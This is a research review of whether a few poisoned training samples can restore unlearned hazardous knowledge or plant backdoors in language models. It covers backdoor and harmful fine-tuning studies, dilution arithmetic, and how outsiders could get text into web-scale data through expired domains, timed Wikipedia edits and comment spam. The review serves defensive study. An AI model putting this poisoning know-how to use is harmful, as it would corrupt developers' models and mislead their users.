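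If larger models are easier to poison and extra clean data barely makes poisoning harder, larger models should need fewer poisoned documents. The pretraining runs don't show this, as 100 documents failed even at 13 billion weights. But the runs tested only three document counts, so they would have missed a modest fall in the number needed. "Near-constant" fairly describes the measurements, but the effects of model size and clean data that might produce this result have been separated only over narrow ranges.

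Other studies disagree about model size. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, models with 3 billion weights misclassified text more than twice as often as those with 770 million after training on the same 100 poisoned samples. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model, with 11 billion weights, was the least affected in another of the paper's experiments. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), poisoned data meant to change a model's attitude to public figures worked for more figures on a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights than on the versions with 12 and 4 billion, the opposite of the trend in Gemma 2. *PoisonForge* (2026) covers 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on data with ten poisoned examples, 1% of the total. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and success had no consistent relationship to size.

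None of these results suggests that larger models are generally better protected. They don't support a rule precise enough to predict how many poisoned samples would undo unlearning in a particular large model.

### How far the fixed count extends

In a short statement with the same title as the paper they co-wrote with Souly and colleagues, Davies and Gal (2025) describe the backdoor as possible "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments only went up to a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens. A run on ten trillion tokens would use almost 40 times as much data. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that the behaviours were simple and that they did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

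The simplicity of the behaviours may matter most, since producing gibberish or switching to German is the same response whatever the prompt. A more complicated behaviour has to work in many different situations, and there is no reason to expect 250 examples to teach it. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned samples.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. They found that a backdoor in a tool-using model again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But the number needed need not be small, since the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Their clean data varied only fourfold, which is a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range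 in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

The other study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether poison in the pretraining data could make a model take a harmful action later, when it works as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer. The researchers, several of whom also worked on the 2024 and 2025 pretraining experiments, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch and put them through clean post-training before testing them.

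The 250 documents that had been enough to make models produce gibberish had no effect at any model size, and 2,500 had almost none. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, or hundreds of thousands of documents, the backdoor worked, and more effectively in larger models. All three model sizes in that comparison trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the difference came from model size, as in Bowen and colleagues' experiments.

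This study is also a rough test of the fixed-count hypothesis for a harder behaviour. In one set of runs, Hu, Hu and colleagues used 50,000 poisoned documents at all three model sizes, with larger datasets for larger models. The backdoor worked moderately often in the middle-sized model and hardly at all in the other two. Success should be similar at every size if it depends on the number of poisoned documents, and should fall steadily as the dataset grows if it depends on their fraction. The results fit neither pattern. However, each size was run only once, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study varied widely with the random seed, so these three runs can't show which hypothesis is right.

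It is also unclear how much of the larger requirement comes from the behaviour itself. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during pretraining, before any post-training could weaken it, whereas Hu, Hu and colleagues measured the harmful action in the finished agent, when clean post-training may already have removed some of the poison's effect. Their data can't show this directly, because the backdoor rarely appeared until fine-tuning had taught the model the format in which an agent receives its tasks.

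### What later clean training removes

Later stages of training differ greatly in how well they remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their language-switching models to answer German questions in English, simulating safety training that teaches a model the opposite of the unwanted behaviour. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, which had taken about as many to create. In Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero.

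Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on the behaviour it triggers and on the type of training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but their backdoor for harmful requests did not, perhaps because safety training works directly against compliance with such requests and contains nothing about gibberish. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning to make models comply with harmful requests also stopped working after clean training with DPO.

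In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 49% in one with 3 billion. The backdoor partly survived a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. In one variant, that stage raised the success rate from 51% to 70%, although it was not meant to teach the backdoor. More training on clean data is therefore not guaranteed to keep weakening a backdoor.

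These studies give developers some reason to train on carefully checked data last, particularly data that directly counters the behaviour they are worried about. Poison in the pretraining data has to survive every later stage of training. The cases where poison failed to persist are therefore less reassuring about the last round of fine-tuning, because no further training follows it before release.

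## Whether a few samples still work inside a large training run

A limited search found no direct test of whether a few forget-set samples still work inside a large training run. Such a test would mix a few of these samples into a large benign dataset, train an unlearned language model on the mixture, and repeat this with different amounts of both. This is the least tested part of the claim, and the evidence for and against it is indirect.

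Two studies come fairly close to testing this. Shilov and colleagues restored their RMU model by training it on a mixture, but the mixture was always half biology text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, studied models that generate images from written descriptions. They report that their unlearning method, ResAlign, keeps working when harmful data contaminates the later training. But they designed ResAlign to withstand later training, and suppressing a kind of image may be quite different from suppressing facts about viruses.

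### What a poisoner might be trying to do

A poisoner might want to restore access to knowledge the model still has. Benign relearning shows that the samples don't have to contain that knowledge.

An attacker might instead aim to teach the model specific facts anew, such as the steps of one procedure. The samples then have to contain those facts, and it makes little difference whether the model once knew them. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows how the two aims differ. In one test of the paper's method, JensUn, the attacker trained the unlearned model on part of the forget set. Before the attack, the model answered none of 20 questions about Salem correctly, and the attack recovered little on that topic beyond what the attacker had supplied. By contrast, a version of NPO designed to resist benign relearning rose to 58% accuracy on the forget set after relearning.

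A poisoner could also make the unlearned knowledge return only when a prompt contains a trigger, so the model would still score low on ordinary tests. Of the poisoner's possible aims, this is the closest to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, but it is harder than making a model produce gibberish because each question needs a different correct answer. The poisoner might pair the trigger with answers to general biology questions and rely on knowledge hidden in the model for the rest. Someone who could tamper with the forget set might plant the trigger during unlearning, before any later training.

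### Teaching new facts in diluted data

Diluting facts in other training data can make them much harder for a model to learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models on the mixture, mostly from scratch. Each biography gave five facts about a person, such as a birth date and an employer. A model with 70 million weights remembered almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the data. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. At a 20% share, the model still remembered almost nothing after longer training in which it saw each biography about 3,000 times.

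Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A model that minimises its average loss should spend its capacity where it saves the most, and a rarely mentioned fact saves little. In simplified form, a fact is worth storing if

f > −L′(M)

where f is the number of times the fact comes up per token of training data, M is the model's capacity in bits and L(M) is the lowest loss per token that a model of that capacity can reach on the web text. The right-hand side is the loss that one more bit of capacity would save on web text. It shrinks as models grow, so a larger model should store rarer facts. Gu and colleagues did find that the share of biographies needed fell with model size, following a power law.

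This condition depends on the fraction f, which halves if someone doubles the web text without adding poisoned samples. However, the theory describes a model that has trained long enough to use its capacity as well as possible, which is unlikely for a large model in a short round of fine-tuning. The biographies also contained 1.6 million separate facts for a tiny model to store. A poisoner with one procedure to teach has an easier task, and would do better to repeat it than to cover a whole subject. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues dropped some of the biographies so that the rest appeared more often, the model remembered significantly more.

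Dilution matters less when the samples have a lot in common. To calibrate their method, Shilov and colleagues trained models on a fixed set of English stories with increasing amounts of Spanish. They found that a model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when a filter missed even a small part of the Spanish text. One per cent of that text was still about 7 million tokens, far more than a few samples. But every Spanish sentence helps a model to predict other Spanish sentences, whereas one person's birth date doesn't help it to predict another's.

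### Whether the backdoor results apply to unlearning

The earlier formula for the effect of a single training step extends to a mixture. Suppose a developer trains once through N samples, of which k are poisoned, in batches of B samples and with learning rate η. As long as the weights change only a little, the log-probability of a hidden answer changes by roughly

(η/B) · (k · g_poison + (N − k) · g_clean)

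Here g_poison is the average dot product between a poisoned sample's gradient and the hidden answer's gradient. It measures how strongly a typical poisoned sample pushes the model towards the answer. g_clean is the same average for the clean samples.

For a backdoor, g_clean should be close to zero because clean text rarely contains the trigger. Dataset size then drops out of the formula and only the number of poisoned samples matters, as Souly and colleagues found. If this also held for unlearning, ten poisoned samples would have about the same effect among a million others as among a thousand.

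Someone who wants to undo unlearning needs the knowledge to show on ordinary prompts, where clean data can also affect the model's answers. If ten samples in a million are poisoned, the clean data has as much total effect as the poison if the average clean sample has a hundred-thousandth of the effect of a poisoned one. An effect too small to notice in a few clean samples could therefore determine whether the full training run undoes the unlearning.

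Some results suggest that training on clean data does not restore hidden knowledge. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text still scored well below their original levels on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Dang and colleagues also report that a few samples from the forget set, or related to it, fully restored the knowledge, while irrelevant samples did not. The related samples could even come from a different subject, since training on samples from WMDP's biology part also restored cybersecurity knowledge, and vice versa.

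Evidence also suggests that clean data can help undo unlearning. All of BLUR's relearning texts had some effect, even the least relevant. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), an image model that had unlearned how to draw Iron Man could draw him again after fine-tuning on unrelated pictures. Li, Gu and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning could make image models almost as harmful as they had been before unlearning.

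They offer an explanation that doesn't require any similarity between the clean data and the hidden content. Suppose later training moves the weights a small distance σ in a random direction. The average increase in harmfulness is then proportional to

σ² · Tr(H)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure of harmfulness at the unlearned weights. Its trace, Tr(H), adds up the curvature in all directions. If unlearning has moved the model into a narrow dip, where harmfulness is low but rises steeply on every side, almost any further training will tend to move it out again. ResAlign therefore simulates later fine-tuning during the unlearning and penalises any increase in harmfulness that results.

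Clean data could also counteract the poison. For instance, a developer's fine-tuning set may contain refusals to hazardous questions, which would push the model away from the answers the poisoner wants. Direct counter-examples like these greatly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor.

Harmless samples may add little to a large training run that already contains similar text. Ten passages of general biology were enough to restore most of an RMU model's score when they were the only training data. But if one document in a thousand is about general biology, a million ordinary documents already include a thousand of them, a hundred times as many as the poisoner adds. Ten more should hardly matter, whether those thousand already restore the knowledge or are too diluted to do so. The poisoner's samples can make a difference only if they are much more effective than ordinary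 biology text, perhaps because they are closer to the forget set, or if the developer has removed biology from the later training data.

A few samples might still work in a large training run because the poisoner only has to bring back knowledge that is hidden in the model. Creating a backdoor means teaching the model a new response, which took more than 100 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. In Łucki and colleagues' experiments, five samples restored hundreds of correct answers that the model could not have learned from them. If clean data affects neither backdoors nor hidden knowledge, undoing unlearning might take fewer poisoned samples than creating a backdoor.

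That head start may not make up for the weaker effect of each sample in a large run. Łucki and colleagues updated the model after every sample, so one sample determined the whole update. In a batch of a thousand, each sample supplies only a thousandth of the average gradient. Common training algorithms rescale gradients, so the effect may not be a thousand times smaller, but the other 999 samples will largely determine the direction of the update.

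A few backdoor samples can work inside a large training run, perhaps because they produce unusually large gradients. A model cannot predict gibberish after a trigger until it has learned the backdoor, but it already predicts a well-written passage of general biology fairly well. A passage of hazardous biology might have a stronger effect on an RMU model, because RMU disrupts the model's processing of such text and the model presumably predicts it badly. This is another reason to test hazardous and harmless samples separately.

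### Harmful examples in customers' fine-tuning data

The most closely related experiments on mixing harmful samples with other training data concern refusal training rather than unlearning. Researchers have studied how much harmful material a customer's fine-tuning data must contain before a chatbot answers requests it would normally refuse.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ten other examples, which contained nothing openly toxic but trained the model to put obedience first, also worked. But in each attack the ten examples were the whole dataset. Like the early relearning experiments, these results show that a few poisoned samples can be enough when they aren't mixed with other data.

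Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers, then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of short texts, with some harmful instructions and compliant answers mixed into the fine-tuning data. An automatic moderation model then checked the model's answers to new malicious requests, and the harmful score is the share it flagged as unsafe. The table shows the results without any special defence.

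| Total samples | Harmful samples | Harmful share | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 44.7% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 51.0% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 49.1% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 51.6% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 53.6% |

The scores tracked the number of harmful samples somewhat more closely than their share of the dataset. Results were nearly the same with 200 harmful samples in 2,000 (10%) as with 250 in 5,000 (5%). With the share fixed at 10%, raising the number of harmful samples from 100 to 200 increased the score by more than six points. But the model went through each dataset 20 times, so the larger datasets also gave it more training steps. It saw the 250 harmful samples 5,000 times in total, and none of these mixtures had a share of harmful samples close to ten in a million.

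Another test gives a rough idea of the effect of fewer harmful samples. Huang and colleagues used a moderation model to filter 5,000 samples before fine-tuning, of which 500 were harmful in one case and 1,000 in another. They reported a miss rate of 7.71%, which implies that about 39 and 77 harmful samples got through. The harmful scores after fine-tuning were 35.0% and 38.8%, compared with 46.2% and 46.3% without the filter. A few dozen samples seem to have had little effect in this mixture. However, the same moderation model also did the scoring, and the samples it missed were ones it had classified as harmless. The same number of other harmful samples might have raised the score more.

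Huang and colleagues also ran the fine-tuning on a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training. Its harmful score was 24.1% after clean fine-tuning and 54.9% when 5% of the samples were harmful. This increase of about 31 points was twice that of the safety-trained model, so harmful samples can greatly raise the score by teaching the model to give harmful answers, without undoing any safety training.

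A more recent paper, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker who hides a small share of harmful examples in an ordinary dataset, but its test attack used 500 examples that were all harmful. Three defended models refused all ten test requests before the attack and between 20% and 50% of them afterwards. One defence retained 20% of its refusals in one run and 40% in another with the same settings. Akram and colleagues acknowledge that mixed datasets with varying harmful shares still need testing.

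Even a thorough mixing test on refusals would be an imperfect substitute for one on unlearning, for several reasons:

- A model that refuses a question may be able to answer it as soon as it becomes willing. Every harmful example demonstrates the same thing, compliance, so a few examples can change the response to many requests. An unlearned model may have to recover many separate facts or repair its processing of a whole subject.
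- Clean data probably affects refusals differently. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets also weakened safeguards, though less than harmful examples did. Such datasets mostly show an assistant doing as users ask, which works against refusal, but they don't normally demonstrate hazardous biology.
- A harmful score measures whether the answer looks unsafe. A model could give a detailed but wrong recipe and score as badly as one that knew the right recipe.

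The comparison is still useful if unlearning mostly works like refusal training, as Roger argues. But Łucki and colleagues compared the two only with undiluted samples, so their results don't show that dilution would affect both kinds of model the same way.

### Comparing the amounts of text

The 250 documents that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs totaled 420,000 tokens. That is about 3% of the 13 million biology tokens needed to bring an RMU model's loss back to normal, or less than two training steps' worth of text in that 50-step test. But it is 84 times as much text as ten short samples would contain if each had 500 tokens.

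A poisoner who could place 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens, would have much more text than the ten-sample experiments used, but only 3% of the text used for full recovery. That text could still restore much more than 3% of the lost knowledge, because recovery tends to be fastest at the beginning.

The RMU test also did not test dilution, because biology made up half of its training data. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, a share about 300,000 times smaller. Those documents taught a single response to a trigger, whereas the biology texts had to restore predictions across thousands of articles.

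### An experiment that would decide the matter

A good experiment would vary the number of poisoned samples k and the dataset size N independently. For example, k could be 0, 10, 100 or 1,000, and N could be 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000. Running each combination with three random seeds would take 36 runs for each unlearning method and type of poison. Three of the combinations have the same poison fraction of 0.1%: 10 in 10,000, 100 in 100,000 and 1,000 in 1,000,000. If the fraction determines how much unlearned knowledge returns, about the same amount should return in all three. If the count determines it, ten samples should work about as well in the largest dataset as in the smallest.

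The test questions should concern facts that the samples don't contain. The experiment would also need several controls:

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Unlearned model, same clean data, no poison | Whether the clean data restores the knowledge by itself |
| Unlearned model, poison only | Whether the samples work without dilution |
| Model that never learned the subject, same mixture | How much the samples teach anew |
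| Original model, same mixture | How much the later training changes the score in general |
| Unlearned model, with unrelated samples in place of the poison | Whether the content of the samples matters |

Write s_u(k, N) for the unlearned model's final score and s_c(k, N) for the score of the model that never learned the subject. The amount of hidden knowledge restored by the poison is then

E(k, N) = [s_u(k, N) − s_u(0, N)] − [s_c(k, N) − s_c(0, N)]

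The first bracket measures how much the poison adds to the effect of the clean data. Subtracting the second removes what the same poison would teach a model with nothing to recover.

*UNO* (2025) illustrates why the model without the knowledge is necessary. It ran a relearning attack, with 20 examples and 50 updates, on unlearned image generators and on generators retrained without the forgotten images. Every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, but less on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without the retrained models, some of the recovery on MNIST might have been mistaken for hidden knowledge. The difference between the two datasets is also a reason to test more than one hazardous subject.

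For a subject learned in pretraining, the model without the knowledge would have to be trained on filtered data, and it should otherwise be as similar as possible to the unlearned model. The experiment should compare RMU with a more durable method, since they may respond differently to dilution. It should also test hazardous passages separately from harmless ones on neighbouring subjects, and use clean data both with and without ordinary biology, to show whether harmless poison adds anything that ordinary text doesn't.

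The training should follow the developer's usual practice, with realistic batch sizes and a learning rate that falls during the run. The main runs should spread the poisoned samples through the data, and other runs should place them at the beginning or the end. Because larger datasets take more training steps, a few extra runs should vary the poison fraction while keeping the number of steps constant. To test recovery with a trigger, the researchers would add the trigger to the poisoned samples and ask every question both with and without it.

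Experimenters should record the score at the end of training, not the best score along the way. A score near 50% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the test could detect a moderate recovery but not a very small one. They should also test written answers, because a model can do much worse on these than on multiple-choice questions.

The compute required would be manageable. A million samples of 500 tokens each total 500 million tokens, about 0.2% of what Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model.

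If E(10, N) stayed high as N rose from ten thousand to a million, the premise would hold for that unlearning method on datasets up to that size. If it fell towards zero, dilution would protect the developer against ten samples, and the runs with 100 and 1,000 would show how many more a poisoner needed. E(10, N) could also be near zero because the clean data had already restored the knowledge, leaving nothing for the poison to restore. The runs without poison would show whether this had happened.

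## Whether an outsider can place samples in web-scale training data

Even if ten samples in a large training run can restore unlearned knowledge, an outsider still has to get them into the data. Most early poisoning research assumed the attacker already controlled part of the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether someone with little money and no inside knowledge could gain that control, and found two weaknesses in how people distribute large datasets.

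### Web addresses whose content can change

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses and captions rather than copies of the images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then, an address may return a different image from the one the maintainers saw. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

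An outsider can place samples in web-scale training data cheaply by buying expired domain names. Owners rent their domains, and when one stops paying, someone else can register the name and decide what every address on it returns. The new owner doesn't have to know when the next download will happen, because every later download gets the new content.

Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in 2022 and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list about 400 million and 700 million captioned images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. The summary table in the published version adds three newer datasets and gives slightly different minimums, from 0.01% to 0.61%. Older datasets were generally more exposed,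 but 0.1% of COYO-700M's images were already on expired domains the day it came out, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year. Those domains cost less than $1,000 in total.

These figures measure an outsider's access to the datasets. Carlini and colleagues did not poison any public dataset. They bought six expired domains from each dataset to see whether anyone still downloaded the images, and answered every image request with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

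To see what such access could achieve, they replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images with text. They replaced 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model mislabeled the chosen picture for 60% of the targets. In a second test, a safety filter built on the same kind of model flagged 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

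### Forty thousand images and 250 documents

For $60, a poisoner could gain access to 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is 40,000 images. That is 160 times the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes, so it might seem to be far more access than a poisoner needs.

To restore unlearned biology in a language model, a poisoner needs to add text that the model will learn to predict. Buying an expired domain listed in LAION-400M gives the poisoner control of only the image, because the caption is fixed in the published list. A model that trains on both images and text might learn something from a picture of a page, but Carlini and colleagues didn't test this. Undoing unlearning also means restoring answers to many questions, whereas their attack made a model mislabel one particular picture.

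Split-view poisoning could also work on text if a developer downloads pages from an old list of web addresses. The measurements for images don't show how much text an attacker could control this way, or how much it would cost.

### Editing an encyclopedia before a snapshot

The other weakness affects text from Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead of crawling its live pages. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was copied. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could estimate when a given article would be copied and edit it shortly before. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

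They made no edits to test it. Instead, they estimated the share of articles an attacker could have poisoned from 18 months of edit history and the timing of past snapshots. A malicious edit gets into the snapshot if it comes before the copying and survives until then, so the share is

average over articles of (1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) · (1 − probability that someone undoes it first)

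"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates how much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison by editing articles just before they are copied into a snapshot. Predictions of the copying time were mostly within about 30 minutes, and about 32% of reverted edits stayed up for more than an hour. Under cautious assumptions about both, the paper estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English, and the median was 8.2%.

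Carlini and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to reach such numbers, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so 6.5% would be around 400,000, and a poisoner who wants only a few samples needs far fewer. The estimate also assumes that editors will want to undo the change. A poisoner relying on benign relearning could add accurate paragraphs of general biology, which editors have little reason to remove, so the edits would need no special timing. But Wikipedia already has a lot of biology, so a few more paragraphs would probably change very little.

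The share of a language model's training data that an attacker could poison through Wikipedia depends on the dataset. Zhang, Rando and colleagues calculated that Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data of OLMo, an open language model, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the total. In Dolma 3, a newer dataset from the institute that made OLMo, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of them. The two shares may not be directly comparable, since the first may count text and the second counts documents, but the drop is large. The smaller share protects a developer only if an attack's success depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned, because an attacker could still reach at least as many articles as before.

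### From a web page to the training data

Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, but a crawled page may never reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poisoned text would reach a model in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. To simulate an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, they replaced existing comments in stored pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's cleaning steps. Each percentage in the table is a share of what passed the step before it.

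| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the final data. Most of those pages have no comments. Of the comments that did appear on a page, about 4% reached the final data. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could handle the necessary volume, but they did not try it on live websites, where protections against bots might stop many comments. They also found that only about 23% of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account.

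An attacker may need more than the 250 pages. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about 9,400 words, roughly 3% of the text in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Graf and colleagues mixed short texts that favoured one company over another into the pretraining data of small models. Their lowest dose was 0.001% of the data, or about 520,000 tokens for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion weights. That is about 10,000 texts if each was as long as an inserted comment.

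That dose raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7%, where 50% means no preference. After clean fine-tuning, the figure was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a model without poison. With a hundred times as much poison, it was still only 54.0% after the same fine-tuning. This is another sign that clean fine-tuning at the end helps, though these texts planted a new opinion rather than reviving unlearned knowledge.

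Quality filters did little to separate poisoned pages from clean ones. With their natural comments, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% with poisoned comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Some developers also have a language model rephrase web text before training on it. This removed most of the triggers and nearly all of the gibberish and repeated instructions that Graf and colleagues had inserted, but 65% of the plainly worded claims about companies survived. An ordinary biology passage is more like those claims than like gibberish, so rephrasing would probably preserve much of what a poisoner needs for relearning.

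None of these filters screened for hazardous subjects, but a developer who had made a model unlearn biology might add one that did.

### Guessing which data the developer will use

The 0.13% figure also doesn't account for the developer's choice of data. Common Crawl publishes new crawls regularly, and the largest laboratories may run their own crawlers, with different filters and schedules. The samples can undo unlearning only if the developer trains on them afterward, and an outsider usually won't know when the unlearning took place or whether it did.

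Later training also tends to use much less data than the original pretraining. If m is the number of pages an attacker tries, p the chance that one of them ends up in the cleaned data, and q the share of the cleaned data that the developer trains on, the expected number of poisoned samples in the run is

m · p · q

Suppose p is 0.13% and the developer trains on a random 1% of the cleaned data. The attacker would have to try about 770,000 pages to expect ten samples in the run. The attacker would need far fewer pages if the developer chose mainly biology pages and the attacker wrote about biology. If the developer used only data collected before the attack, none of the attacker's samples would be in the run, however many pages the attacker tried.

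Someone who runs a website could publish whole documents on it instead of relying on other people's comment sections, but a crawler would still have to visit the site and the pages would have to pass the filters. Many similar pages from one new site might also be easier to spot than comments scattered over thousands of sites.

### How a forgotten subject can return without an attacker

Ordinary web pages face fewer of these obstacles, and there are many more of them. In Graf and colleagues' sample, 7.2% of pages with natural comments passed the filters. If crawled pages on a subject pass at the same rate, about 3,500 of them are enough to put 250 into the cleaned data. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the biology forget set behind WMDP consists of published research papers, and a new crawl can pick up the same papers, summaries of them or later work that repeats their findings.

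Checking the sources once does not prevent an outsider from placing samples, because web pages change. Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again in 2022 and found that about 175 million images, more than two-fifths of the dataset, no longer closely matched the originals. Four months later the number was 183 million. They found no sign that an attacker had made these changes, and many were probably harmless, such as resizing or reformatting. But a developer who approves a list of web pages and downloads them a year later may train on text that nobody approved.

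A search found no study measuring how much of a forget set returns in a fresh crawl, or whether that amount restores the knowledge. The evidence on whether ordinary data in general restores it is mixed. If the returning text does restore the knowledge, defences against attackers will not solve the developer's problem. Filtering hazardous text out of the later training data would address both this accidental relearning and any attack that relies on such text. Filtering out everything on neighbouring subjects would also prevent benign relearning, but it would remove useful biology.

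### Content hashes and delayed snapshots

Split-view poisoning has a simple technical remedy. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the maintainers publish the hash of each image as they first saw it, anyone who downloads the dataset can recompute the hashes and discard the images that don't match.

Carlini and colleagues suggested that the maintainers of all ten datasets publish hashes. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now do, and the most popular download tool has an option to check the hashes, which only helps if people use it. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

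Requiring images to match their original hashes also discards good data. Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, has 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably only changed size or format. A hash that ignores small changes would keep them, but an attacker can construct a harmful image that passes such a test. According to Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of LAION-400M made checking optional because many users care more about accuracy than security.

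Peer reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Both are right, since the paper exposed a widespread failure to use a known defence, but a developer who uses that defence is much better protected.

Wikipedia could counter frontrunning by copying its articles in random order over 24 hours. This would protect about 89.5% of articles from malicious edits, given that volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors would catch 90% of bad edits in a day, compared with 50% in five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't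 report that it adopted either measure. Patient attackers could still choose articles that few people read, or make changes that look correct to a human editor.

Neither defence works well for a general crawl. A hash only shows that a page hasn't changed since the maintainers collected it, so a comment posted before then passes the check. A crawl also has no editors to wait for. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments from pages, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive crawls to find new text.

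### Documented cases

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. To look for one, they searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found only one, whose new owner returned an advertisement for every image.

The closest case since then is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda. In 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* that Wikipedia articles cited the network's sites. A later DFRLab audit, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found the network's content in Common Crawl and described "further signs of LLM ingestion". DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to influence language models. The researchers who named this practice "LLM grooming" are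 more cautious. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers to a "potential intent".

The Pravda case is good evidence that an outsider can get text into a major crawl, but weaker evidence that a few samples could affect a model, since the network has published millions of items. Chatbots that repeat the network's claims may not have learned them in training, because many chatbots search the web while composing an answer. Meduza (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, described the network's target as chatbots' "retrieved data". Retrieved text doesn't change a chatbot's weights, so it can't undo unlearning.

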